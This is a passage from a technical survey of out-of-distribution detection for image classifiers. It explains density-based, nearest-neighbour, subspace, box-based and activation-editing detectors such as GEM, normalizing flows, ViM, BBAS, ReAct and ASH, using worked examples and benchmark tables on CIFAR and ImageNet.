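The good results mostly depend on having ten or more inputs from the same source. A system that has to accept or reject one image at a time can't average this way. The test also fails when ID and OOD inputs have the same likelihoods. A Glow model trained on CelebA, a set of face photos, gave CIFAR images nearly the same likelihoods as faces, so the CIFAR images scored as more typical than new faces.

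A variant of the test uses the latent vector z that the flow computes from each input. Training pushes these vectors towards a standard Gaussian, so the test can check whether the length of z is close to √d, where d is the number of dimensions. Osada, Takahashi and colleagues point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Reconstruction Error and Typicality-Based Penalty* (2022) that using only the length discards too much information. In five dimensions, for example, (√5, 0, 0, 0, 0) has exactly the expected length even though four of its entries are zero.

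The problem is more obvious in 1,024 dimensions, where the vector (32, 0, ..., 0) also passes. Its first entry is 32 standard deviations from the mean, which would practically never happen by chance. The latent density can't flag it either, because the density of a standard Gaussian depends only on length.

### Is the model wrong, or the test?

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, reject the typical-set explanation. That explanation implies that SVHN images, which show street numbers, lie in a high-density region of the CIFAR-10 distribution and so are plausible CIFAR-10 images. They argue that the true density of these images should be very low and that the model has estimated it badly. On this view, the typicality test works around an error in the model.

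They also prove that no method can be guaranteed to beat chance without assumptions about which OOD inputs matter, because for any detector one can construct an OOD distribution concentrated on the inputs it accepts.

*Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) considers the same two explanations. It notes that some energy-based models do give these outliers a lower likelihood, which suggests that the failure is not inevitable. But in its experiments, the densities of those models are inaccurate away from the training data. The Gaussian example is mathematically sound, but the evidence that it explains the failure on images is weak.

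### What carries over to features

A density fitted to a classifier's late features depends less on an image's smoothness or contrast than one fitted to pixels, because these properties matter less for classification than the image's contents. A flow fitted to the features of a CIFAR-10 classifier can detect SVHN images, which Glow, a flow fitted to pixels, failed to do.

High dimension remains a problem because feature vectors often have 512 to 2,048 entries. A two-sided threshold would catch the shortened feature vector from the earlier example, since its squared distance of 375 would be about 14 standard deviations below the average if the features were Gaussian. It would still miss OOD inputs with ordinary distances.

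Estimation error remains too, because the model has to learn a density in hundreds of dimensions from limited examples. Using features instead of pixels also adds a problem, because the classifier may give an OOD input nearly the same features as an ID one, as with the dogs and cats in Li and colleagues' experiment.

### Summing over the classes

The simplest step beyond the Mahalanobis detector keeps its Gaussians and changes how they combine. The Mahalanobis detector uses only the nearest class, whereas the density of a mixture adds up the contributions of all classes. Morteza and Li (2022), in *Provable Guarantees for Understanding Out-of-Distribution Detection*, call the resulting score GEM. With the sign set so that higher means more unfamiliar, it is:

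OOD score(x) = −log [sum over c of exp(−d_c/2)]

Here d_c is the Mahalanobis distance to the mean of class c. The score has the same form as the energy score, with −d_c/2 in place of each logit. If every class is Gaussian with the same covariance and all classes are equally common, the score equals −log p of the features plus a constant. If some classes are more common than others, each exponential must be weighted by its class's share of the data.

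In the earlier two-class example, the means are (0, 0) and (6, 0) and the covariance is diag(4, 0.25).

| Point | Distance to A | Distance to B | Mahalanobis score | GEM score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | 2.25 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 0.43 |
| (−3, 0) | 2.25 | 20.25 | 2.25 | 1.12 |

The two points are equally far from their nearest class, so they have the same Mahalanobis score. But both classes contribute equally to the density at (3, 0), while class B contributes almost nothing at (−3, 0). The density at (3, 0) is therefore twice as high, and GEM scores it as more familiar.

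GEM's sum over classes can't change the score by much. Morteza and Li note that for k classes, the log of the sum exceeds the log of its largest term by at most log k. With 1,000 classes this is 6.9, or 13.8 in squared distance. With 1,024 Gaussian features, the squared distances of ordinary inputs have a standard deviation of about 45, so GEM and the Mahalanobis distance will rank most inputs the same way.

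They tested the score on wide ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, using the same six OOD datasets for both. They took the results for the other detectors from Liu and colleagues.

| Detector | CIFAR-10, FPR95 | CIFAR-10, AUROC | CIFAR-100, FPR95 | CIFAR-100, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 33.01% | 91.88% | 73.60% | 79.56% |
| Mahalanobis | 36.96% | 93.24% | 57.01% | 82.70% |
| GEM | 37.21% | 93.23% | 57.03% | 82.67% |

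Morteza and Li emphasise that GEM's FPR95 on CIFAR-100 is 16.57 points lower than the energy score's. The Mahalanobis detector's FPR95 is lower by 16.59 points, so GEM's sum contributed nothing to this gain.

Their guarantees assume that the ID features follow the Gaussian mixture and the OOD features follow another Gaussian with the same covariance. Under these assumptions, they bound the difference between the average summed exponentials for ID and OOD inputs. This difference goes to zero as the OOD mean approaches the class means. They also show that performance falls as the number of features grows. The bounds do not give an error rate for a real network, whose features may be far from Gaussian.

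A mixture can also have several Gaussians per class or be fitted without labels. The usual fitting method, expectation-maximisation, alternates between estimating the probability that each example belongs to each Gaussian and using those probabilities as weights to update the means and covariances. One full covariance for 1,024 features has 524,800 distinct entries, so adding Gaussians quickly leads to the estimation errors that Maciejewski and colleagues found with separate covariances. GEM uses a single layer, but other detectors link mixtures across layers.

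### Constraining the network first

An engineer who controls training can also try to prevent the classifier from giving different inputs the same features. Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021) do this in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, which combines a constraint on the network with a simple Gaussian mixture.

The constraint uses residual connections and spectral normalization. A residual block adds a learned change g(x) to its input x. Spectral normalization limits the largest factor by which a layer's weights can stretch a difference between two inputs. If g can stretch a difference by at most a factor c, and c is below 1, then the block satisfies:

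(1 − c) · ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖[x + g(x)] − [x′ + g(x′)]‖ ≤ (1 + c) · ‖x − x′‖

The left side prevents the block from mapping two different inputs to the same output. With c = 0.5, each block keeps at least half of the distance between them. The guarantee weakens with depth, since ten such blocks might keep only about a thousandth of the distance. It also depends on the distance between inputs, so it doesn't ensure that two photos with similar pixel values but different animals end up far apart.

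After training, the engineer fits one Gaussian to the features of each class, with a separate mean and covariance, and weights it by the class's share of the training data. The OOD score is −log of the total density. The method uses the softmax probabilities separately to identify ID inputs that could belong to several classes, such as the earlier photo of a cat beside a dog, whose features may be familiar even though its label is ambiguous.

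The fit takes only one pass over the training data, but it needs labels and enough images in each class to estimate its covariance. The constraint requires control over training, so it isn't an option for a downloaded network.

### How a normalizing flow computes a density

A normalizing flow is an invertible neural network, so every output corresponds to exactly one input. It maps a feature vector f to a latent vector u = g(f) of the same length, and training makes the latent vectors of ID inputs resemble samples from a standard Gaussian. The density of the features then follows from the change-of-variables formula:

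log p(f) = log q(g(f)) + log |det J(f)|

Here q is the standard Gaussian density, and J is the matrix of derivatives of g at f. The determinant measures how much g stretches or shrinks the space around f. If g doubles the volume of a small region around f, the original density at f is twice the latent density at g(f).

A single Gaussian is the special case g(f) = W(f − μ), where W is the matrix from the Mahalanobis detector with WᵀW = S⁻¹. The Jacobian determinant of this map is the same everywhere, whereas a nonlinear flow can stretch or compress the space by different amounts in different places.

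Many flows use coupling layers, which change part of the vector and leave the rest unchanged. Suppose a layer receives the features (2, 3) and keeps the second one. Two small networks compute a log-scale and a shift from the 3, say 0.5 and −1. The first feature becomes exp(0.5) · 2 − 1 ≈ 2.30. The layer is easy to invert because the unchanged 3 is enough to recompute the scale and shift. The log-determinant equals the log-scale, 0.5.

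If this were the whole flow, the latent vector would be (2.30, 3), with a Gaussian log-density of −8.98. Adding 0.5 gives log p = −8.48, so the OOD score would be 8.48. A real flow stacks many layers and reorders the entries between layers so that every entry can change.

### A flow on penultimate features

Cook, Lavoie and Waslander (2024), in *Feature Density Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Normalizing Flows*, apply this to a finished classifier, whose weights they leave unchanged. Their procedure has four steps:

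1. Run the training images through the classifier, with the same random image alterations that its own training used, and record the penultimate features.
2. Divide each feature vector by its length.
3. Train a ten-block Glow flow for one pass through the data to maximise the average of log p.
4. Score a new input by −log p of its scaled features.

The detector needs hidden activations and training inputs, but no labels or example outliers. The tests used two ImageNet classifiers, a ResNet-50 and the transformer Swin-T. The table gives AUROC values. ReAct is a detector that clips unusually large activations before computing the energy score.

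| OOD dataset | ResNet-50: softmax | ResNet-50: ReAct | ResNet-50: flow | Swin-T: softmax | Swin-T: ReAct | Swin-T: flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textures | 80.49% | 90.44% | 98.20% | 81.72% | 85.48% | 92.94% |
| iNaturalist | 88.39% | 96.43% | 81.75% | 89.86% | 90.01% | 92.15% |
| SUN | 81.64% | 94.42% | 78.61% | 81.26% | 81.50% | 81.96% |
| Places | 80.53% | 91.93% | 72.46% | 80.33% | 79.28% | 77.02% |

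The flow was clearly the best detector on Textures. On the other three datasets, which show plants, animals and scenes, it did worse than maximum softmax probability with ResNet-50 features but led on two of the three with Swin-T features. The Textures result alone is therefore a poor basis for choosing a ResNet-50 detector for those kinds of images. Cook and colleagues present the method as strongest on far-OOD data, which fits these results.

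In the CIFAR-10 results, the flow's advantage again depended on the OOD dataset. On a ResNet-18, the flow reached 96.06% on SVHN, compared with 88.62% for softmax and 87.12% for energy. On the near-OOD dataset CIFAR-100, it reached 85.93%, slightly above softmax (85.86%) but below energy (88.35%).

Much of the flow's success came from scaling the features. Without scaling, the AUROC on CIFAR-100 fell from 85.93% to 57.68%. On the ImageNet ResNet-50, the AUROC on iNaturalist fell from 81.75% to 49.78%, no better than chance. For Swin-T the effect was mixed, with gains of up to 5 points on Textures and iNaturalist and small losses on the two scenery datasets. Although a flow can in principle learn heavy tails and varying lengths, these results show that a flexible model may still need the scaling that Müller and Hein used with a Gaussian.

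### More training can make a flow worse

Training a flow for longer fits it more closely to the training features, but can make it worse at detecting OOD inputs. In one of Cook and colleagues' tests, with CIFAR-10 as the ID dataset and SVHN as the OOD dataset, the first recorded AUROC was 96.1%, and it was 84.4% about a thousand epochs later.

Overfitting was part of the reason, as the gap between the likelihoods of training images and new ID images grew. But the AUROC began to fall long before the loss on new ID images stopped improving. During that period, the flow was still modeling ID features better, but the likelihood of OOD features was also rising. The training objective rewards higher density on ID features and does not directly penalize higher density on OOD features.

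This makes it hard to know when to stop training. The usual rule, stopping when the loss on held-out data gets worse, would end training far too late. The best stopping point also depends on the OOD dataset and the network, and an engineer can't find it without OOD samples. Cook and colleagues therefore trained for one epoch throughout. But one epoch of ImageNet-1K contains about 25 times as many images as one epoch of CIFAR-10, so the amount of training still varies with the dataset.

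More accurate density estimates also didn't always lead to better detection. On CIFAR-10 features, RealNVP, a simple flow, had an AUROC of 92.13% on SVHN and 86.33% on CIFAR-100. Residual Flows, which estimate densities more accurately, reached 96.89% and 80.32%. Glow was close to the best on both, with 96.99% and 85.87%. Glow's result on SVHN varies between 96.06% and 96.99% across the paper's tables, so gaps of less than a point between flows mean little.

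The classifier strongly affected how well flows detected OOD inputs. Cook and colleagues trained flows on the features of 80 pretrained ImageNet networks, using Textures as the OOD dataset. AUROC tended to be higher when feature vectors of same-class images pointed in similar directions (a correlation of 0.72) and lower when features spread more evenly over all directions (−0.68). An engineer can measure both properties with ID data alone, but this test does not show whether they predict success on near-OOD images.

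### Starting from a Gaussian

A flow can also start from the Gaussian fit and learn only a correction. Zisselman and Tamar (2020) do this in *Deep Residual Flow for Out of Distribution Detection*. The linear part of their flow reproduces a Gaussian, and nonlinear layers then model how the features depart from it. (Despite the similar name, this is not the Residual Flow architecture that Cook and colleagues tested.)

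The residual flow study tested a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, with ImageNet pictures as the OOD inputs. At the threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs, the Gaussian approach detected 56.7% of OOD inputs and the residual flow detected 77.5%. This is direct evidence that departures from a Gaussian can carry useful information. But the study predates Mahalanobis++, so it can't show how much of the gain would remain if the Gaussian also used scaled features.

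Energy-based models allow a similar correction without requiring an invertible network. They define the density as:

p(f) = exp(−E(f)) / Z

E is a learned function that gives each feature vector an energy, and Z is the constant that makes the total probability 1. Z is usually impossible to compute, but it is the same for every input, so E alone can rank inputs. Training lowers the energy of real ID features and raises it for features sampled from the model. Unlike the energy score, which is computed from the classifier's logits, E requires additional training.

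In *Hybrid Energy Based Model in the Feature Space for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Lafon, Ramzi and colleagues (2023) add a learned correction to the energy of a simpler density, such as a Gaussian mixture. If the correction is zero, the original detector remains. An engineer can therefore test the correction by comparing the two detectors on the same features, since any improvement must come from the correction.

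### Reconstructing features with a diffusion model

A diffusion model learns to remove noise. When applied to features, it can detect OOD inputs if it restores ID features more accurately than OOD ones. *Diffusion-based Layer-wise Semantic Reconstruction for Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) uses features from several layers at once.

They run each image through an encoder already trained on ImageNet and record feature maps from successive stages. They average each map over its positions to get one vector per stage. They then subtract the mean of each vector's entries, divide by their standard deviation, and join the vectors. With EfficientNet-b4 as the encoder and five stages, this gives 720 features. The division gives each stage's vector a nearly fixed length, so this method also includes a form of feature scaling.

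The next step adds random noise ε to the joined vector z_0:

z_t = √a · z_0 + √(1 − a) · ε

The number a is close to 1 when the noise step t is small and falls as t grows. A network of 16 blocks learns to recover z_0 from z_t by minimizing the mean squared error. At test time, the detector adds noise to a new input's features, removes it in several steps and compares the result with the original features.

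The comparison can use the mean squared error or the cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors agree in direction, regardless of their lengths. A reconstruction with the right direction but half the length therefore has perfect cosine similarity but a nonzero squared error. Yang and colleagues' main score, MFsim, is the negative of the average cosine similarity over the stages.

A single Gaussian shows why reconstruction error can reveal unfamiliar features. Suppose the ID features have mean 0 and covariance diag(4, 0.25), as in class A, and let a = 0.9. The best possible denoiser pulls its input towards the mean, most strongly in directions where ID features vary little. Without the random noise, it reconstructs (3, 0) as (2.92, 0) and (0, 2) as (0, 1.38). The errors are 0.08 and 0.62, so (0, 2) looks far more unfamiliar than (3, 0), as it does by Mahalanobis distance. A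 trained diffusion model can make the same kind of correction for a distribution that isn't Gaussian.

Yang and colleagues got the best results with a small amount of noise, at about steps 3 to 10 of a possible 100. At step 1, there was so little noise that the model restored ID and OOD features equally well. With much more noise, too little of the original vector remained for the model to restore either.

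### Results and dependence on the encoder

The detector needs ID training inputs and access to several layers, but no labels. Yang and colleagues tested two encoders on the same six OOD datasets. The table gives the average FPR95. "Best alternative" is the lowest average among four detectors based on the classifier, including softmax and energy.

| ID dataset | Encoder | Best alternative | Diffusion, squared error | Diffusion, MFsim |
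|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | EfficientNet-b4 | 11.55% | 20.75% | 2.51% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50 | 33.32% | 54.72% | 8.89% |
| CIFAR-100 | EfficientNet-b4 | 51.71% | 52.95% | 14.78% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-50 | 54.71% | 27.33% | 24.21% |

MFsim had the lowest average in all four cases. The squared error depended much more on the encoder. When CIFAR-10 was the ID dataset, its FPR95 on SVHN was 21.15% with EfficientNet-b4 but 94.79% with ResNet-50. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the method relies on the quality of the encoder's features.

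Both encoders were trained on ImageNet's varied photos, so they may separate objects that a network trained only on CIFAR-10 would confuse. That makes the results hard to compare with those of CIFAR-trained classifiers. MFsim's FPR95 on Textures and Places365 was 0% in every case. CIFAR images are only 32 pixels wide, so differences in sharpness may have helped to separate them from these larger photos.

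The advantage disappeared on a near-OOD pair. Using EfficientNet-b4, with CIFAR-10 as the ID dataset and CIFAR-100 as the OOD dataset, MFsim had an FPR95 of 53.70%, worse than softmax at 52.04%. The squared error did slightly better, at 48.87%. When the datasets were swapped, MFsim's AUROC was only 64.58%.

On ImageNet100, a set of 100 ImageNet classes, squared error had an average FPR95 of 23.57%, compared with 45.34% for the best alternative. But on iNaturalist, which consists of photos of plants and animals, its FPR95 was 71.88%, worse than the 57.88% of softmax. The flow also had a good average but failed on such photos.

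Yang and colleagues show examples of the detector rejecting ID images with heavy shadows and accepting OOD images of cars and ships, which resemble CIFAR-10 classes. It also accepted OOD images with colours similar to those of ID images. The early stages of an encoder preserve colour and texture, so including them may bring back some of the dependence on surface statistics that hurts models of raw pixels.

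Working with features made the detector much faster than a diffusion model of pixels, at about 1,000 images per second against 11. (Here the diffusion model serves only as a detector; finding inputs unfamiliar to an image generator is a separate problem.)

### When the flexibility is worth it

To show that a more flexible model helps, a study has to compare it with a Gaussian on the same features. GEM meets this condition and performs the same as the Mahalanobis distance. Zisselman and Tamar's residual flow clearly outperforms a Gaussian, but in a comparison without feature scaling. Cook and colleagues scale the features but compare their flow only with scores based on the classifier's output.

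Yang and colleagues compare three flexible models on the same multi-layer features. With CIFAR-10 as the ID dataset, the average AUROC across seven OOD datasets was 81.18% for an autoencoder, which compresses and restores its input. It was 96.84% for a variational autoencoder, which compresses each input to a distribution, and 99.81% for the diffusion model. This supports diffusion over the other two, but the comparison did not include a Gaussian. Their separate Mahalanobis baseline is labelled "SimCLR", after a contrastive training method, and they do not state that it uses the same features.

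None of these results shows a flow or diffusion model beating a Gaussian fitted to the same scaled features. Comparing the flow's 98.20% on Textures with Mahalanobis++ results on other networks can't show which method is better, because the classifier alone can change the result by a wide margin.

The Gaussian is therefore the better starting point for most engineers. Fitting it takes one pass over the data, with no need to choose when to stop training. A fair comparison with a flow or diffusion model uses the same scaled features and training images for both, and tests both on near-OOD and far-OOD inputs. Without labels, the fair baseline is one Gaussian fitted to all the scaled features together.

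## Scoring by neighbours, subspaces and edited activations

Some detectors use distances or subspaces in the features instead of fitting a density to them. Others change the activations, run the network's final layer on the result and compute an ordinary score from the new logits.

### Distance to the k-th neighbour

Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, score an input by its distance to nearby training features:

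1. Run the training images through the network, record their penultimate features and divide each vector by its length.
2. Scale the new input's features f in the same way.
3. Compute the ordinary distance from the new vector to every stored vector, and sort the distances.
4. Use the k-th smallest distance as the OOD score.

OOD score(x) = ‖f/‖f‖ − z_(k)‖

Here z_(k) is the k-th closest stored vector. With two features, the scaled vectors lie on a circle, so an angle describes each one. Suppose the training vectors are at 0, 10 and 20 degrees and k is 2. A test vector at 15 degrees is 0.09 away from each of its two nearest neighbours, at 10 and 20 degrees, so it scores 0.09. A test vector at 90 degrees scores 1.29, its distance from the second-nearest neighbour, at 10 degrees.

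A larger k makes the score somewhat less sensitive to stray training images. If a mislabelled image put a fourth training feature at 90 degrees, the test feature there would score 0 with k = 1, but 1.15 with k = 2. Sun and colleagues chose k = 50 for CIFAR-10 and k = 200 for CIFAR-100 from ten values between 1 and 5,000. However, a large k can give high scores to ordinary members of rare classes. If a class has only 100 training images and k is 200, the 200th neighbour always belongs to another class.

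The score is closely related to the density of training features near the new vector. A ball around that vector that just reaches the k-th neighbour contains k training vectors, so a large ball means that training features are sparse there. The method assumes no particular shape for the distribution of features. Sun and colleagues applied a statistical test to each class's features and rejected the Gaussian assumption at the 5% level. But with thousands of images per class, such a test can detect even small departures from a Gaussian, so the rejection doesn't show that a Gaussian detector will work badly.

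They compared the two approaches on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. The figures are FPR95.

| OOD dataset | Mahalanobis | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 9.24% | 27.97% |
| LSUN | 67.73% | 18.50% |
| iSUN | 6.02% | 24.68% |
| Textures | 23.21% | 26.74% |
| Places365 | 83.50% | 47.84% |
| Average | 37.94% | 29.15% |

The Mahalanobis distance did better than the nearest-neighbour method on three of the five datasets, but its average is higher because of the other two, LSUN and Places365. Sun and colleagues present the nearest-neighbour method's lower average as evidence for that method.

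The nearest-neighbour detector had a more consistent advantage on a network with contrastive training. It averaged 11.07%, against 16.52% for the Mahalanobis-based SSD+, and did better on four of the five datasets. Contrastive training lowered the nearest-neighbour average by 18 points, far more than the gap between the two detectors. Sun and colleagues conclude that the method needs compact, normalised features, and report that plain nearest-neighbour distances on an ordinary classifier's features did not work well.

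In later results, Gaussian-based detection did better than nearest neighbours. Mahalanobis++ had a lower average FPR95 than the nearest-neighbour detector on all 44 of Müller and Hein's ImageNet networks, although both methods scale features to length one. A likely reason is that Euclidean distance gives every direction the same weight. Kamoi and Kobayashi found much of the signal in directions where training features hardly vary, and small deviations in those directions add little to Euclidean distance.

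### The cost of storing every feature

ImageNet-1K has about 1.28 million training images. Storing a vector of 1,024 features for each image, at four bytes per feature, takes about 5 gigabytes. The Mahalanobis detector needs about 8 megabytes for the same network. An exact nearest-neighbour search also compares each new input with all 1.28 million vectors, which takes about 1.3 billion multiplications.

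Sun and colleagues used Faiss, a library for fast similarity search. They note that approximate searches can take milliseconds even with billions of images. Storing a random tenth of the features would cut memory use to about half a gigabyte, but k would have to shrink by a similar factor to cover the same neighbourhood.

An engineer can add a class just by appending its features, but replacing the network makes all the stored vectors useless. The detector also includes one vector for each training image, and a developer with private training data may not be allowed to release these vectors.

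Its main assumption is that OOD features lie farther from the training features than ID features do. This assumption fails when the network gives an unfamiliar object features like those of a familiar class, as it did with the dogs and cats in Li and colleagues' experiment. Storing features from more cat images would not help in that case.

### Measuring what lies outside the training subspace

Training features usually vary a lot in some directions and very little in others. Virtual-logit matching (*ViM*; Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) measures how much of a new feature vector lies outside the high-variance directions and combines this with the logits.

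The engineer first shifts the features so that each logit is a weighted sum with no added constant. If W holds the classifier's weights and b its constants, the new origin is o = −(Wᵀ)⁺b, where ⁺ denotes the pseudoinverse. The engineer then finds the D eigenvectors of XᵀX with the largest eigenvalues, where each row of X is one shifted training vector. These eigenvectors are the directions in which the shifted training features have the most squared length, and they span the principal subspace.

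The residual is the length of the part of a new vector outside this subspace. It needs rescaling before it can be compared with the logits:

α = (average largest logit on training images) / (average residual on training images)

virtual logit = α · residual

Wang and colleagues add the virtual logit to the list of real ones, as if it belonged to an extra class for unfamiliar inputs, and use that class's softmax probability as the OOD score. An equivalent score, which ranks all inputs in the same order, is

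OOD score(x) = α · residual + E

where E is the energy score. For the cat-dog-truck network, suppose the average largest logit is 9 and the average residual is 3, so α is 3.

| Input | Logits (cat, dog, truck) | Energy | Residual | Virtual logit | ViM score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear photo of a cat | 9, 4, 1 | −9.007 | 3 | 9 | −0.007 |
| Airplane with the cat photo's logits | 9, 4, 1 | −9.007 | 5 | 15 | 5.993 |
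| Airplane with low logits | 5, 0, −3 | −5.007 | 3 | 9 | 3.993 |

The residual separates the first two inputs, which no logit-based score can do. The third input has an ordinary residual but can be detected by its high energy.

Wang and colleagues also tested the residual alone. It worked well on Textures but less well on iNaturalist, whose plants and animals differ from ImageNet classes in fine details. They attribute the weaker result to the residual containing no information about which class an input resembles. On BiT, a large residual network trained on ImageNet-1K, the combined score had an average AUROC of 90.91% over four OOD datasets, compared with 86.62% for the best alternative.

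ViM needs training inputs but no labels. With 1,024 features, its directions take up at most 4 megabytes, and scoring an input takes about as much computation as running the final layer again.

*In or Out?* (2023) describes the premise as meaningful features lying in a low-dimensional subspace, with OOD features also extending outside it. An OOD input will pass as in-distribution if its features stay inside the subspace and produce large logits. Müller and Hein's results for SwinV2-B suggest that the features of near-OOD inputs often stay inside. Compared with energy alone, ViM lowered the FPR95 on iNaturalist from 13.9% to 1.7%, but raised it on the near-OOD dataset SSB-hard from 47.8% to 75.7%. The two scores had almost the same average FPR95, 35.7% and 35.5%.

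### Using the tight clusters of late training

If training continues after the loss has levelled off, the features of each class tend to contract around the class mean, and the class means spread out evenly. Researchers call this neural collapse. In *NECO*, Ben Ammar, Belkhir and colleagues (2023) hypothesise that neural collapse also affects where the features of OOD inputs lie, and they build a post-hoc detector on the resulting geometry.

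After complete collapse, nearly all the variation in CIFAR-10 training features would lie in the nine directions that separate the ten class means. The core of the NECO score is the proportion of a feature vector's length that lies within the main directions:

proportion = ‖part of f inside the principal subspace‖ / ‖f‖

A low proportion suggests an OOD input, so one minus the proportion can serve as the OOD score. Suppose the principal subspace is the first of two axes. A training feature at (4.9, 1) has a proportion of 0.98, and a test feature at (3, 4) has a proportion of 3/5 = 0.6. Doubling the test feature to (6, 8) doubles its residual from 4 to 8 but leaves the proportion at 0.6, so this part of the score does not depend on the feature's length. The detector stores only the principal directions, as ViM does.

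It can fail if training stopped before each class's features contracted around their mean, or if OOD features contract towards the same class means. Collapse also leaves fewer unused dimensions when there are many classes. For example, the means of 1,000 classes can span 999 of SwinV2-B's 1,024 dimensions.

NECO nevertheless did well on that network in Müller and Hein's tests, with an average FPR95 of 28.9%, close to the 26.7% of Mahalanobis++. Its average FPR95 ranged from 69.1% to 76.6% on three ordinary ResNets and was 46.0% over all 44 networks.

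### Boxes around clusters of training features

A box describes a group of training images more compactly than a list of neighbours does. It consists of the smallest and largest value of each feature in the group. If three images have features (1, 4), (2, 5) and (3, 4), the box runs from 1 to 3 in the first feature and from 4 to 5 in the second.

Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues (2026), in *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection*, build on a 2020 method that only accepted or rejected inputs. Their detector, BBAS, gives a graded score. One version counts the features outside the box, and another adds up how far outside they are. For the box above, the point (2.5, 4.5) scores 0 on both. The point (4, 7) is outside by 1 in the first feature and 2 in the second, so its count is 2 and its distance is 3.

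One box per class would contain a lot of empty space. If the training features were (0, 0), (5, 5) and (10, 10), the box would also accept (0, 10), because a box ignores correlations. Yahiaoui and colleagues therefore divide each class into clusters and fit a box to each cluster. They use a clustering method that avoids long, thin clusters, and set the number of clusters per class to the square root of the number of training images, rounded down. An input's score for a class is its score for the best-fitting box in that class.

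The simplest version uses only the boxes of the predicted class. An aggregated version averages the scores of all classes, weighted by the network's probability for each. If the network gives an input a 60% probability of being a cat and 40% of being a dog, and the scores for the two classes are 10 and 40, the aggregated score is 0.6 · 10 + 0.4 · 40 = 22. When two classes have similar probabilities, the score therefore depends on both.

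For convolutional networks, BBAS also records each feature map's smallest value, largest value and fraction of positive values before the network averages the map. It scales the vectors of smallest values, largest values and penultimate features to length one.

Yahiaoui and colleagues tested BBAS on the OpenOOD networks, a ResNet-50 for ImageNet-1K and ResNet-18s for the other datasets. The table gives AUROC because FPR95 has two conflicting definitions. "Boxes" is the aggregated version of BBAS with counts.

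| ID dataset | OOD type | Mahalanobis | Nearest neighbours | ViM | Boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Far | 89.72% | 92.96% | 93.48% | 94.50% |
| CIFAR-100 | Far | 69.39% | 82.40% | 81.70% | 88.65% |
| ImageNet-200 | Far | 74.72% | 93.16% | 91.26% | 94.83% |
| ImageNet-1K | Far | 74.25% | 90.18% | 92.68% | 95.11% |
| CIFAR-10 | Near | 84.20% | 90.64% | 88.68% | 90.74% |
| CIFAR-100 | Near | 58.69% | 80.18% | 74.98% | 79.96% |
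| ImageNet-200 | Near | 61.93% | 81.57% | 78.68% | 83.58% |
| ImageNet-1K | Near | 55.44% | 71.10% | 72.08% | 78.60% |

The boxes had the highest AUROC of these four detectors in seven of the eight rows. On two transformers trained on ImageNet-1K, their near-OOD AUROCs were 82.33% (ViT-B/16) and 83.02% (Swin-T). The best alternative on ViT-B/16 was the relative Mahalanobis distance, at 80.09%. On Swin-T it was GEN, a score computed from the class probabilities, at 78.97%.

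Some of the gain came from the extra layers, which the nearest-neighbour detector did not use. With penultimate features alone, the unaggregated boxes had a far-OOD AUROC of 92.52% on CIFAR-10, slightly below nearest neighbours. Yahiaoui and colleagues did not compare the boxes with Mahalanobis++, so their results don't show whether boxes beat a Gaussian fitted to scaled features.

On ImageNet-1K, the rule for the number of clusters gives about 35 boxes per class. Storing them for the 1,024 penultimate features alone would take about 290 megabytes, compared with 5 gigabytes for stored neighbours. Building the detector for CIFAR-100 took 60 seconds, including 46 seconds to run the network.

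The limits of a box depend on single images, so one mislabelled photo can stretch the box a long way. Yahiaoui and colleagues suggest leaving out training images that the network misclassifies or classifies with low confidence. Small clusters also make the limits noisier. On CIFAR-100, which has only 500 images per class, using more clusters slightly reduced near-OOD performance.

### Clipping and pruning activations

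Large activations can make an OOD input look familiar, because they raise its logits. The detector in *ReAct* (2021) limits this effect by capping every penultimate activation at a value c:

edited activation = min(a, c)

The engineer sets c from the activations on ID data, for example at their 90th percentile. The final layer then turns the edited activations into logits, from which the detector computes the energy or another score.

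Suppose the cat logit is the sum of three activations and the other logits are too low to matter. The energy is then minus that sum. With a cap of 1:

| Input | Activations | Energy | Clipped activations | Energy after clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ID | (0.8, 0.9, 1.2) | −2.9 | (0.8, 0.9, 1) | −2.7 |
| OOD | (0.5, 0.7, 9) | −10.2 | (0.5, 0.7, 1) | −2.2 |

Before clipping, a single large activation makes the OOD input look much more familiar than the ID one, and clipping reverses this order. The method only needs to store the cap. It assumes that unusually large activations are a sign of OOD inputs. If the network instead recognises familiar classes by a few large activations, clipping removes the evidence that an ID input is familiar.

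*Extremely Simple Activation Shaping for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) introduced ASH, which edits each input using only that input's own activations. It sets all activations below a chosen percentile to zero. The version called ASH-P leaves the remaining ones unchanged, ASH-B gives them all the same value, and ASH-S multiplies them by exp(r), where

r = Q / Q_p

Q is the sum of the activations before pruning, and Q_p is the sum of those that remain. A later method, SCALE, multiplies all the activations by exp(r) and prunes none.

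For an input with activations (1, 1, 2, 6), keeping the top two gives Q = 10 and Q_p = 8, so the ratio is 1.25 and the multiplier is 3.49. For (0.1, 0.1, 2, 7.8), Q is also 10 but Q_p is 9.8, so the multiplier is only 2.77. Scaling therefore raises the logits most when the activations are spread out, which helps if ID activations are more spread out than OOD ones.

ASH needs no training data, but its percentile needs tuning. In the original tests, ASH-B and ASH-S had the best results on almost all OOD datasets with an ImageNet ResNet, and ASH-S had an average FPR95 of 15.05% on CIFAR-10.

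Both ReAct and ASH start after the network has averaged each feature map, and averaging can hide useful differences. A map with values (0, 0, 0, 4) and one with (1, 1, 1, 1) both average 1, but only the first has a clear peak. Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found in *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Neural Activation Prior* that ID images tend to have higher peaks at the same average. They divide each map's maximum by its mean and square the ratio, which gives 16 and 1 for the two example maps. The average over all maps is the image's score, and a low score suggests an OOD input.

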